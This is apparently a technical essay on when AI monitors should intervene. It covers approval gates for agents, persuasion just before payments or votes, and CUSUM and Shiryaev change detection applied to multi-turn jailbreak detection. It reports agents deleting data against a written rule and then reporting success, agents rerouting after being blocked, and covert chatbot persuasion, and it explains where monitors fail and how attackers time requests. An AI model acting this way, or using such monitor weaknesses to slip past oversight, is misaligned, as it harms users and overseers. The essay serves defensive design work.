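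The three models tested did much better with clear written rules, making the right decision at least 97% of the time when a policy stated which actions needed approval. Yet PocketOS's agent deleted the volume even though, according to Crane, it had a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Pochampally's rule tests were short and mostly artificial, while PocketOS's agent was in the middle of a longer task and had just hit an obstacle. Rules are worth writing, but something other than the model has to enforce them.

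Some agents reveal a problem one turn too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes tasks where a request to cancel something could match more than one item. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it went ahead with a cancellation, but only after the cancellation, which could not be undone. A one-turn delay is meant to give the monitor this kind of evidence. Requiring the agent to write its summary for the user before it cancels might reveal the same information in time.

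Other agents never mention the problem. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash did both and reported success, even though the deletion destroyed the archive it had just made.

A newer benchmark, *From Evidence to Action* (2026), uses 656 cases to test whether an agent has established the relevant facts about the exact target of an action before acting, a step that PocketOS's agent skipped. But a survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), notes that the leading benchmarks it reviews don't score whether the agent kept a way to reverse its actions. An agent can therefore get a perfect score for a deletion that would be disastrous if the instructions turned out to be wrong.

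### How often to ask a person

For very large harms, the earlier calculation favored asking for confirmation every time. This is practical only if the requests are rare enough for people to keep reading them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how often different rules would ask for approval. They also looked at 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action:

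| When the agent has to ask | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions covered, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, with a check on data leaving after a read | 1,904 | 29 |

The third rule covers 11 more harmful actions than the second, with only nine more approval requests. All 11 depend on treating a web page request as a possible leak, so the gain reflects that type of attack more than approvals in general. The third rule still interrupts most work. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request.

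Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. The replay can't measure it, because no person answered the requests, but it does show how severe fatigue would have to be to make the narrowest rule the safest. The third rule requires approval 75% more often than the first and covers about three times as many harmful actions, so it would stop more of them unless the extra requests made reviewers less than a third as likely to reject a harmful action. This threshold is rough because it is based on only 29 attacks. If a reviewer approved every request, none of the three rules would stop any harmful actions.

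Automatic blocking avoids fatigue but can make the agent much less useful. Ray tested a small model as an automatic gate, and successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. However, the gate stopped 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Another model stopped only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

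Blocking also changes what the agent tries next. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. After refusing a call, a monitor should therefore check the agent's next attempts at least as carefully as it checked that call. Because agents react to being blocked, recordings of unchecked agents are limited evidence of how a gate would perform, which affects the statistical guarantees that calibration can offer.

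The best way to reduce approval requests is to make fewer actions permanent, but simple snapshots may not help much. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, saving copies of files before the agent added to them removed only one of the 1,904 requests in harmless runs. Changes to the service can do more. If a hosting company delays every deletion by 48 hours, an agent may no longer need approval for each one, as long as the company notifies someone who would spot a mistake.

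Where permanent actions remain, staging can combine many review requests into one. A person who reviews 20 changes together is interrupted once instead of 20 times, and can see how the changes relate to each other. Permanent changes should appear separately at the top, because someone skimming 19 harmless edits could easily miss a deletion.

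## When persuasion comes just before a decision

A monitor can stop an agent from deleting a folder by holding the tool call. But when an assistant talks someone into a payment, a signature, a vote or a donation, the person takes the last step, often in another app or on paper, and the monitor has access only to the conversation. Later conversation can reverse a change of opinion, but it can't recover money that a thief has withdrawn or undo a vote already cast. So the monitor has to assess how soon the person might act as well as how manipulative the conversation is.

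### What fades and what stays

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. In its donation experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 professional fundraisers, both of whom argued for giving to Save the Children. These conversations had a median length of five turns and ten minutes. A control group had a conversation on an unrelated topic. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

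About four and a half months later, the same people faced a new donation decision, and neither effect was detectable. Opinions faded too. In three companion experiments on UK policy issues, a conversation with AI moved people's agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, only 1.9 points remained. But the first donations were real money, and they did not fade with the persuasion. If a thief had been collecting instead of a charity, the victims would have recovered their judgment but not their savings. (A £1 windfall is, of course, much easier to part with than savings.)

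Slow, covert persuasion looks far less urgent. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the users into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

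The main measure of opinion was a three-question scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on it by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36. One of the questions asked about a payment of $1,500 a month. When the answers to that question are treated as votes on a ballot proposal, the covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

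The covert arguments were rare and short. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered one, and the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. A monitor that waits one turn before acting on this kind of steering therefore lets through very little harm.

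Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points in the same survey as the conversation, so they describe someone who votes on the spot. A side experiment gives some idea of how long such effects last. A chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the last survey, compared with 0.059 when the window was the final seven days. Recent openings weren't randomly assigned, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with persuasion mattering most just before a decision.

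### Opinion is a poor guide to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a monitor could infer how close a user is to acting from an estimate of how far the user's opinion has moved. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models argued for eight real petitions. Anyone who agreed could go to a separate website and sign with a name and email address. The conversations averaged about five turns and raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

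Versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies, a moderate link could still exist. But the strategies also ranked differently on the two measures. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones increased signatures by 20.6.

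The effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. They can go from agreeing to acting without changing their opinion, so a monitor that checks only for changed opinions would miss this. More useful signs that someone is close to acting are an amount, a payee, a link, a deadline, or a plan for when to act. For a vote, the monitor also needs facts from outside the conversation, such as the election date and whether people can already vote by post.

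### How early the change shows

Most persuasion experiments ask for people's opinions only before and after the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked after every message from GPT-5 in four-turn conversations. Of the 84 people whose records they grouped, about half barely changed their opinions. The others changed theirs about eleven times as much on average, with large shifts early on, and then moved partway back.

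Sasaki and Inaba (2025) report similar evidence from a Japanese experiment in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*. GPT-4.1 spent five turns encouraging 480 people to eat better, and the participants afterwards rated how far they had accepted the argument at each turn. With a single AI persuader, acceptance rose from turn 1 to turn 2 but did not change significantly from turn 3 to 4 or from 4 to 5. Some participants also saw a second AI play a fellow listener who gave in at turn 3, and these participants' acceptance jumped at that turn. A fraudster who plants fake satisfied investors in a group chat might produce a similar late jump.

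*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that in longer discussions, people changed their stance less and less often, and from turn 21 they mostly kept it. Much of the change of opinion may therefore have already happened by the time a monitor has seen three or four turns. That matters less if the opinion can still change back and the person won't act on it soon.

A monitor can't ask users for their opinion after every message, so it has to infer persuasion from the text or from the model's internal state. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tried the second approach with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained a probe on about 100 synthetic conversations for each outcome and applied it after every turn of other conversations. In one set, people tried to talk each other into a charity donation over about 20 turns. The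 probe distinguished donors from non-donors best at turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would give. In conversations between two AI models, it did best in the last turn or two, which was also when the decision came.

The probe seems mostly to detect a decision that someone has just announced, which is too late for a monitor that needs to act beforehand. Refusals were detectable earlier, at turns 3 to 5, when signs of a disagreeable or anxious personality identified many of the people who would say no. The opposite signs did not reliably identify those who would say yes.

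The probe sometimes performed worse when given extra turns. Practical details and goodbyes obscured decisions that had been clear a few turns earlier, and in one conversation a cheerful farewell after a flat refusal raised the persuasion score again. A monitor that waits one turn should therefore add the new score to the old one rather than replace it.

### A scam in six turns

Suppose a fraudster uses a company's AI model to run a fake investment adviser, and the company's monitor checks each reply before delivery. A retired teacher with £10,000 in savings starts a conversation. Losing the money would be as bad as 200 false interventions. As before, the second look catches 90% of real cases and repeats 20% of false alarms.

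The added harm, D, is 200 multiplied by the chance that the teacher pays before the monitor's next look. During the first five turns, the loss from a missed case, M, is only 10, because a later check on payment details would catch 95% of scams. The probabilities below are invented:

| Turn | The adviser's reply | Probability of a scam | Chance of payment before the next look | Wait if a scam is less likely than |
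|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about savings and plans | 1% | 0% | 44% |
| 2 | Recommends a fund that pays 9% | 5% | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | Answers doubts with other customers' stories | 10% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 4 | Mentions that the rate ends on Friday | 20% | 0.2% | 36% |
| 5 | Asks how much to invest and from which bank | 25% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 6 | Gives an account number for the transfer | 30% | 50% | 0.7% |

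The evidence of fraud hardly changes between turns 5 and 6, since an honest adviser also has to say where to send the money. But the limit for waiting falls by a factor of 40 because the teacher can now pay. At turn 6, D is 100, and M is also 100 because half of the loss is still to come. Even the 1% from the first turn would now be too high to wait.

Reply 6 is the closure turn, so the monitor should hold it and look up who owns the account. If the monitor waited one turn, it would see the teacher's next message, but that message could be "Done, I've sent it."

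This example assumes that blocking reply 6 still works, but by then the teacher may believe in the fund and get the account number by phone. Suppose each extra turn of the adviser's talk raises the chance that the teacher pays despite the block by one percentage point. D then rises by 2 and the limit at turn 4 falls from 36% to 19%, so the monitor should act at turn 4, two turns before the payment details. The monitor can wait during early turns only if the user would still listen at the end.

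### Delaying the payment instead

Consumer law and banking have remedies that delay an act, or keep it reversible for a time, without interfering in the conversation before it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule lets buyers cancel many sales made in their homes until midnight on the third business day after the sale. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online, by phone or on the doorstep, and neither rule requires the buyer to give a reason.

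The UK lets banks hold suspicious payments. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the country's financial conduct regulator, explains the rules, which took effect in October 2024 and cover payments in sterling within the UK:

- A bank can delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order.
- By the end of the next business day, it must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
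- It can use the time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank, and must release the payment as soon as it has established that it should.
- It must normally tell the payer about the delay and the reason, and cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

A cooling-off period depends on the buyer having second thoughts and the seller returning the money. That can work against a pushy company that can be traced, but a thief won't give a refund. Time alone may also not bring second thoughts quickly. In the social media experiment, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, so three days might do little unless the buyer also talks to someone or learns something new. A bank hold keeps the money in the payer's account while the bank brings in a second opinion, so it doesn't rely on the victim having doubts.

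The strongest figures on UK scam policy concern a requirement that banks reimburse victims who were tricked into making a payment. The country's payments regulator, the PSR, reports that this requirement cut losses by an estimated £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which did not evaluate the law on delayed payments, so they are not evidence that holding payments works.

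The evaluation does show two problems that holds could also cause. Extra checks made payments harder for honest customers, an effect that Frontier Economics could not quantify. Fraudsters also moved to payments outside the rule. If the rule caused most of the rise in international scams, this shift added about £39 million a year in losses. The power to hold payments doesn't cover international transfers either. Banks told the FCA that a victim who trusts the fraudster may pay through another provider. The rules therefore leave banks free to talk the customer out of paying, and an AI company could do the same when it holds a reply.

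### Honest advice also comes last

People ask for advice when they are about to decide, so a monitor that intervenes whenever persuasion comes just before a decision will keep stopping good advisers. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of them strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Both chatbots were persuasive just before the choice, so such a monitor would have stopped the helpful one too. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, with a disclosed interest, did not weaken its influence, so a disclosure would not have protected the investors.

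A change in the user's opinion doesn't identify the bad adviser either. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations with AI shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. Sometimes nothing in the conversation identifies the bad adviser. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had people choose a book from a large catalog in which a fifth of the products were secretly sponsored. A recommendation for a sponsored book can read exactly like an honest one, and only someone who knows about the sponsorship can tell them apart.

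The objection is right that being close to a decision isn't evidence of manipulation. In the inequality, closeness raises D but doesn't change p. But as with other very large harms, the limit can fall so low that the monitor stops nearly everyone, including honest advisers. A false intervention may also do more harm at the last moment, for example when a home buyer has to pay a deposit by five o'clock. That raises the limit, as it did for emergency calls, and the monitor would then have to let many real scams through.

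Holding a reply for a few seconds to check the account holder's name is much less disruptive than refusing it, and the monitor can apply this check to every reply that contains payment details. The FCA makes a similar distinction for banks, which can question a customer about any unusual payment but need facts that point to fraud before they delay it.

This works less well for a vote, because a monitor cannot look up the correct choice the way it can look up an account or compare two funds' fees. It can still check factual claims, such as a polling date. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert steering by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time. An audit after election day can expose a biased chatbot but cannot change the votes already cast.

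## Setting the threshold when each turn of delay adds a little harm

When a chatbot slowly reinforces a user's delusion or steers their opinion over several weeks, one more turn usually does little harm. The monitor can then collect evidence over many turns, and the operator has to decide how much is enough. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. In its basic form, the monitor's scores follow one probability distribution until some unknown turn and another from that turn on. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change while keeping the average number of turns before a false alarm (the average run length) above a chosen value.

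Suppose the scores of harmless turns are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of harmful turns follow N(1,1). A single score is then weak evidence, because about one in six harmless turns scores higher than the average harmful turn.

### Wald's test and the unknown starting turn

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald solved a simpler problem, in which either every turn of the conversation is harmful or none is. His sequential probability ratio test adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. With the two distributions above, the logarithm for a score x is

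log(likelihood ratio) = x − 0.5.

A score above 0.5 is therefore evidence of harm, and a lower score is evidence against it. The test flags the conversation as harmful when the sum reaches an upper limit, clears it when the sum reaches a lower limit, and otherwise continues for another turn. Limits of 4.6 and −4.6 (4.6 is the logarithm of 100) keep the false-alarm and miss rates at or below 1% each. The test then takes about 10 turns on average, while a test with a fixed number of turns would need 22 for error rates of 1%.

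Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer turns on average, whether the conversation is harmful or harmless (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). The proof assumes that the scores are independent and that their distributions are known.

But harm can begin partway through a conversation. Twenty harmless turns lower the sum by about 10, so Wald's test would normally have cleared the conversation and stopped. If the monitor kept adding anyway, each harmful turn would raise the sum by only 0.5 on average, so it would take another 20 turns to get back to zero. A long harmless history like the one Allan Brooks describes would delay the alarm even more.

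### CUSUM by hand

The statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with CUSUM, which never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + log(likelihood ratio)).

Here are six turns worked by hand. The last column shows the probability, according to Shiryaev's rule, that harm has begun. The next part explains the rule.

| Turn | Score | Score − 0.5 | CUSUM total | Probability of harm |
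|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 18% |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 34% |

The total at any turn is the largest sum you can get by choosing when harm began. Here, the sum is largest if harm began at turn 3, just after the total was last at zero.

To set the threshold h, the operator can use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. With b = h + 1.166, it gives for these distributions

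average run length ≈ 2(e^b − b − 1)

mean delay ≈ 2(e^(−b) + b − 1).

A threshold of 2.85 gives an average run length of about 100 turns and a mean delay of about 6 turns. In the example, the alarm comes at turn 6. A Shewhart rule, which looks only at the current score, needs a threshold of 2.33 for the same average run length, and none of the six scores in the example is close to 2.33. A harmful turn's score crosses that threshold only 9% of the time, so the mean delay is about 11 turns.

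CUSUM's advantage depends on the individual scores being weak. If harmful turns averaged 3 instead of 1, the Shewhart rule would need only 1.3 turns, so using earlier scores would gain almost nothing. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Shewhart rule also has the best chance of catching harm on the very turn it begins. This matters when the detection window is only a turn or two.

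*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) also gives a guarantee that doesn't rely on an approximation. The average run length is at least e^h, so a threshold of 4.6 guarantees 100 turns if the scores are independent and both distributions are known. This guarantee is very cautious. In this example, a threshold of 4.6 would give a true average run length of about 630 turns and raise the mean delay from 6 turns to 9.5. Simulating the scores to find the threshold avoids most of that extra delay.

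### Shiryaev's rule

CUSUM doesn't use any estimate of how often harm begins. If the operator has one, the monitor can calculate the probability that harm has already begun, using a rule that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s. Let ρ be the chance that harm begins on any given turn, p the probability after the last turn, and L the likelihood ratio of the new score. The monitor first allows for the chance that harm has just begun, then takes the new score into account:

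q = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = qL/(qL + 1 − q).

Shiryaev's procedure updates the p from the waiting inequality after each turn and raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold. He proved that this gives the shortest mean delay for a given probability of a false alarm, provided that ρ is the same on every turn.

The table uses ρ = 1%, which gives a 34% probability of harm after turn 6. With ρ = 0.1%, the same six scores give 5%. The CUSUM total is 2.9 in both cases, so an operator who uses CUSUM has to account for how rare harm is when choosing the average run length.

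*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) simulated Shiryaev's rule for these two distributions with ρ = 1%. An alarm threshold of 80% gave false alarms in 12% of runs and a mean delay of 6.9 turns. A threshold of 99% cut false alarms to 0.6% but doubled the mean delay to 13.9 turns. The 80% threshold guarantees that at most 20% of runs end in a false alarm. The actual rate is lower because p usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

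### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM to be practical and did not prove that it was the best possible rule. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) provided a standard for judging it, the mean delay in the worst case, when harm begins at the least favorable turn and follows the least favorable earlier scores. By this measure, CUSUM approaches the best possible performance as the average run length grows. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same measure, whatever the average run length.

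For CUSUM, the worst case is harm that begins when the total is at zero, as it always is on the first turn. The 6-turn figure describes this case, and the alarm comes sooner on average if earlier scores have raised the total. Lorden counts an alarm on the first harmful turn as a delay of one, while Veeravalli and Banerjee count it as zero. By Lorden's count, a 6-turn delay means that a monitor that checks replies before delivery lets through about five harmful replies, because it can still stop the sixth.

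Worst-case delay is a sensible standard for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can time a request for the worst moment, but it is pessimistic for a delusion, which nobody times to evade a monitor. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen with an average run length of 1,000, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev's rule was faster when the change came later.

Moustakides' result also applies to a monitor that waits a turn after each CUSUM alarm and intervenes only if the next score confirms it. An ordinary CUSUM with the same average run length as this combined rule has a worst-case delay no longer than the rule's. If the theory's assumptions hold, an operator who wants the monitor to wait longer before intervening should therefore raise the threshold instead of adding a fixed wait. Raising it from 2.85 to 3.35 adds about one turn of delay and increases the average run length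 from about 100 turns to 170.

### Choosing the average run length

The right average run length depends on the cost of a false alarm, F, and the added harm per turn, D. Suppose F = 1 and harm begins once in 1,000 turns on average. The total costs below combine the false alarms in 1,000 turns with the harm done during CUSUM's mean delay:

| Average run length | CUSUM delay | Shewhart delay | Total cost, D = 0.5 | Total cost, D = 5 |
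|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 turns | 6.1 turns | 11 turns | 13 | 40 |
| 1,000 turns | 10.5 turns | 55 turns | 6.2 | 53 |
| 10,000 turns | 15 turns | 305 turns | 7.6 | 75 |

For the smaller harm, an average run length of 1,000 is the best of the three, and for the larger harm it is 100. A simple formula gives about the same answers:

best average run length ≈ I × F/(ρ × D).

Here I is the average evidence from one harmful turn, 0.5 in this example. When D is ten times larger, the best average run length is ten times shorter, so the alarm comes four or five turns earlier. The run length doesn't need to be exact. For the smaller harm, setting it ten times too long raises the total loss only from 6.2 to 7.6, while setting it ten times too short doubles the loss.

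The quality of the scores affects the delay more than the threshold does. Halme and Koivunen show that, for long average run lengths, the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of that length and in inverse proportion to I. If harmful scores averaged 0.5 instead of 1, I would fall to a quarter of its value. Making false alarms ten times rarer would then add about 18 turns of delay instead of about 5.

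### When the harm speeds up

So far, we have assumed that each harmful turn does the same amount of damage. But some harms compound, as when an agent builds new work on a corrupted file or a leaked secret passes from one system to the next. Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, notes that an exponential penalty for delay may suit losses that grow exponentially after the change.

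Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, found the best rule for such cases. If the harm per turn grows by a factor β, an alarm on the nth harmful turn has the penalty

1 + β + β² + … + β^(n−1) = (β^n − 1)/(β − 1).

The best rule is a CUSUM that adds log β to the total on every turn, where β is the factor by which harm grows each turn, and uses a higher threshold to keep the same average run length. If harm grows by 20% a turn, log β is 0.18, so a harmful turn raises the total by 0.68 on average instead of 0.5. For an average run length of 1,000 turns, the threshold has to rise from about 5.1 to 7.2.

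The mean delay then increases slightly, from 10.5 turns to 11.2, but by an approximate calculation the expected harm falls by roughly half. This is because the modified rule makes very long delays rarer, and those delays cause most of the harm when harm compounds. If harm grows by 10% a turn, the modified rule reduces the expected harm by only about 5%.

Poor also shows that ordinary CUSUM can be "arbitrarily unfavorable" compared with the best rule. In the example with 20% growth, this happens at an average run length of a few thousand turns. Harm then grows faster with each turn than the probability of no alarm so far falls, so the expected harm in an endless conversation is infinite.

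Ordinary CUSUM is good enough for the delusional replies measured in *DelusionEval*. Their rate grew by only about 0.5% of its starting value each turn, so the correction would be 0.005. If harm instead grows by more than 65% a turn, log β exceeds 0.5 and the total tends to rise even in harmless conversations. The monitor would eventually interrupt everyone, so a hold or a confirmation step makes more sense for harm that grows this fast.

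Poor fixes the average run length, while Liang fixes the penalty for each false alarm and lets the number of false alarms vary. In Liang's setting, a larger penalty for delay means an earlier alarm, including when an exponential penalty replaces a linear one.

In a numerical example from Liang, the best threshold for the probability of harm falls from 17% to 1.1% when the harm per unit of time rises from half the harm of a false alarm to five times that harm. Harm begins at a rate of 5% per unit of time, so even with no evidence, the probability would pass 1.1% after about a fifth of a unit. A monitor with that threshold is therefore reacting more to the passage of time than to anything the user has done.

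### SafeDream's lead of about one turn

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied CUSUM to jailbreaks in which a user gradually talks a model into giving a harmful reply. They measured the alarm's lead, which is how many turns it came before the first harmful reply. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

The monitor reads the internal state of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, after each user message and before the reply. A classifier turns this into a risk score between 0 and 1. SafeDream then converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a CUSUM total.

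If the total is close to the threshold, SafeDream forecasts the next three turns instead of waiting for another one. A small network simulates them 16 times, eight with messages from attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. A large gap between the two sets of totals triggers an early alarm. The forecast adds no new evidence from the user, so in this respect it is more like a hold than a one-turn delay.

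The results on three collections of simulated attacks were as follows:

| Benchmark | False alarms | Mean lead | Mean lead after a one-turn delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 7.9% | 1.11 turns | 0.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 6.6% | 1.20 turns | 0.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 8.0% | 1.06 turns | 0.06 turns |

On average, a one-turn delay would therefore use up nearly all of the lead. An alarm with a lead of zero still comes before the harmful reply, but a delay would let that reply through. The mean doesn't show how often this would happen. If 45% of attacks had a lead of zero and the rest had a lead of two turns, the mean would be 1.1, and a one-turn delay would let the first harmful reply through in 45% of them.

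The false-alarm rates are per conversation. XGuard-Train conversations average about five turns, so a 7.9% rate is roughly one false alarm in 60 harmless turns. That is high for a service with millions of users, which helps explain why an operator might want a second look.

On XGuard-Train, removing CUSUM from SafeDream lengthened the lead from 1.11 turns to 1.49 but raised false alarms from 7.9% to 13.8%. Without the forecast, the lead was only 0.53 turns, so a one-turn delay would put the average alarm after the harmful reply. False alarms also rose to 10.2%. Removing one way to trigger an alarm can't by itself add false alarms, so that version must have had a different threshold or different training, which makes the forecast's effect harder to judge.

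The lead also depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. If one classifier's flag is enough, the mean lead on XGuard-Train is −1.53 turns. The alarm then comes about a turn and a half after the harmful reply on average, so an operator who regards a partly harmful reply as serious has no spare turn. If all three classifiers have to agree, the mean lead is 1.54 turns. This three-turn difference is much larger than the delay an operator would be considering.

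The false-alarm rates may also be too low. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, and replaced any conversation in which one of the three classifiers flagged a turn. Real users write plenty of harmless messages that such classifiers would flag.

### Where conversations break the assumptions

The proofs for CUSUM assume independent scores, known distributions and an abrupt change. Conversations usually break all three assumptions.

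A harmless user like the toxicologist, whose questions keep scoring high, might average 0.5 instead of 0. CUSUM's total then doesn't tend to fall, and with a threshold of 2.85, the average run length drops from 100 turns to about 16. An attacker whose messages also average 0.5 would set off the alarm after the same 16 turns, instead of the 6 that the operator expects. No threshold can distinguish these two people by their scores.

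SafeDream may have a similar weakness, because it subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations. In the worked example, this would mean subtracting 0 instead of 0.5 from each score, which would also cut the average run length to 16 turns at the same threshold. The benchmark conversations are too short to show the problem clearly, since those in SafeMTData average about nine turns. In a conversation of several hundred turns, random variation alone could push the total over the threshold.

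Its scores also aren't independent, since the model's internal state at each turn reflects the whole conversation so far. One suspicious message can raise several later scores, and CUSUM then counts the same evidence repeatedly. Moustakides' proof that CUSUM is optimal doesn't cover scores like these, though Yan and colleagues call the method provably optimal.

Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension of CUSUM that partly corrects for dependence between scores by conditioning each score's likelihood ratio on the earlier scores. Under certain conditions, it is still close to optimal when the average run length is long. In the earlier example where false crossings tended to repeat, the first crossing would add 4.4 to the total and the second only 0.5. The operator needs recorded conversations to estimate these likelihood ratios, and can use the same conversations to set a threshold without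 assuming any distribution.

The alarm comes later when the change is gradual. Suppose the mean score rises by 0.1 a turn and reaches 1 after ten turns, as it might when a user slowly loses touch with reality. Without random variation, the total would stay at zero for the first five turns and cross 2.85 at turn 13, compared with turn 6 after an abrupt change. Much of this delay may do little harm, because the early turns are only mildly harmful, but an operator who relied on the 6-turn figure would overestimate the monitor's speed.

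The theory also assumes that the stream of scores never ends. Most chatbot conversations last only a few turns, so users would often leave before a monitor with a mean delay of 6 turns raised an alarm. Resetting the total to zero at the start of each conversation also creates the worst case for CUSUM, which is another reason to carry evidence over between conversations.

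## Setting the threshold when only the next turn or two count

CUSUM aims for a short average delay, which suits harm that grows a little each turn much better than harm that is complete almost at once. Suppose one monitor catches half of all cases on the first harmful turn and the rest on the twentieth, while another always takes three turns. The second has the shorter average delay, 3 turns against 10.5. But if the harm is a deleted database, the first monitor saves half the databases and the second saves none.

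Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023) point out in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* that it is too late to detect a physical or computer attack once it has hit its target. In such cases they count a late alarm as a miss. The operator should then look for the rule that, at a given average run length, is most likely to raise an alarm within the detection window.

The length of the window depends on how the harm begins. If the first sign of trouble is a command to delete the only copy of a folder, the window is one turn. If an agent first reads a password it doesn't need and then emails it to a stranger, the window is two turns, because an alarm at either step prevents the leak.

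### One turn: only the current score counts

For a one-turn window, *Multiple Optimality Properties of the Shewhart Test* (Moustakides, 2014) proves that no rule with the same average run length as the Shewhart rule has a better worst-case chance of catching harm on the turn it begins. For one false alarm per 100 turns, the threshold is the score that 1% of harmless turns exceed.

In the previous section's N(0,1) to N(1,1) example, that threshold was 2.33, and a harmful turn exceeds it 9.2% of the time.

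The monitor loses nothing by ignoring all the earlier scores. An alarm counts here only if harm begins on this turn, so every earlier score comes from a harmless turn. Moustakides assumes that scores are independent, so the earlier ones contain no information about whether harm is beginning now.

A monitor could lower its threshold after a suspicious turn, but it would have to raise it after other turns to keep the same run length. Suppose it uses 2.17 after an above-average score and 2.58 after a below-average one. The false-alarm rates are 1.5% and 0.5%, which still average 1%. The chances of catching harm are 12.1% and 5.8%, for an average of 8.9%, slightly worse than before. An attacker who strikes after a below-average score has only a 5.8% chance of being caught.

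The proof uses a limit that applies to every rule:

worst-case chance of catching harm at once ≤ average likelihood ratio at a false alarm / average run length.

In the example, the Shewhart rule's false alarms have an average likelihood ratio of 9.2, and dividing by 100 gives 9.2%. No other rule with this run length has a higher average. The Shewhart rule also reaches the limit exactly, because its chance of catching harm is the same on every turn.

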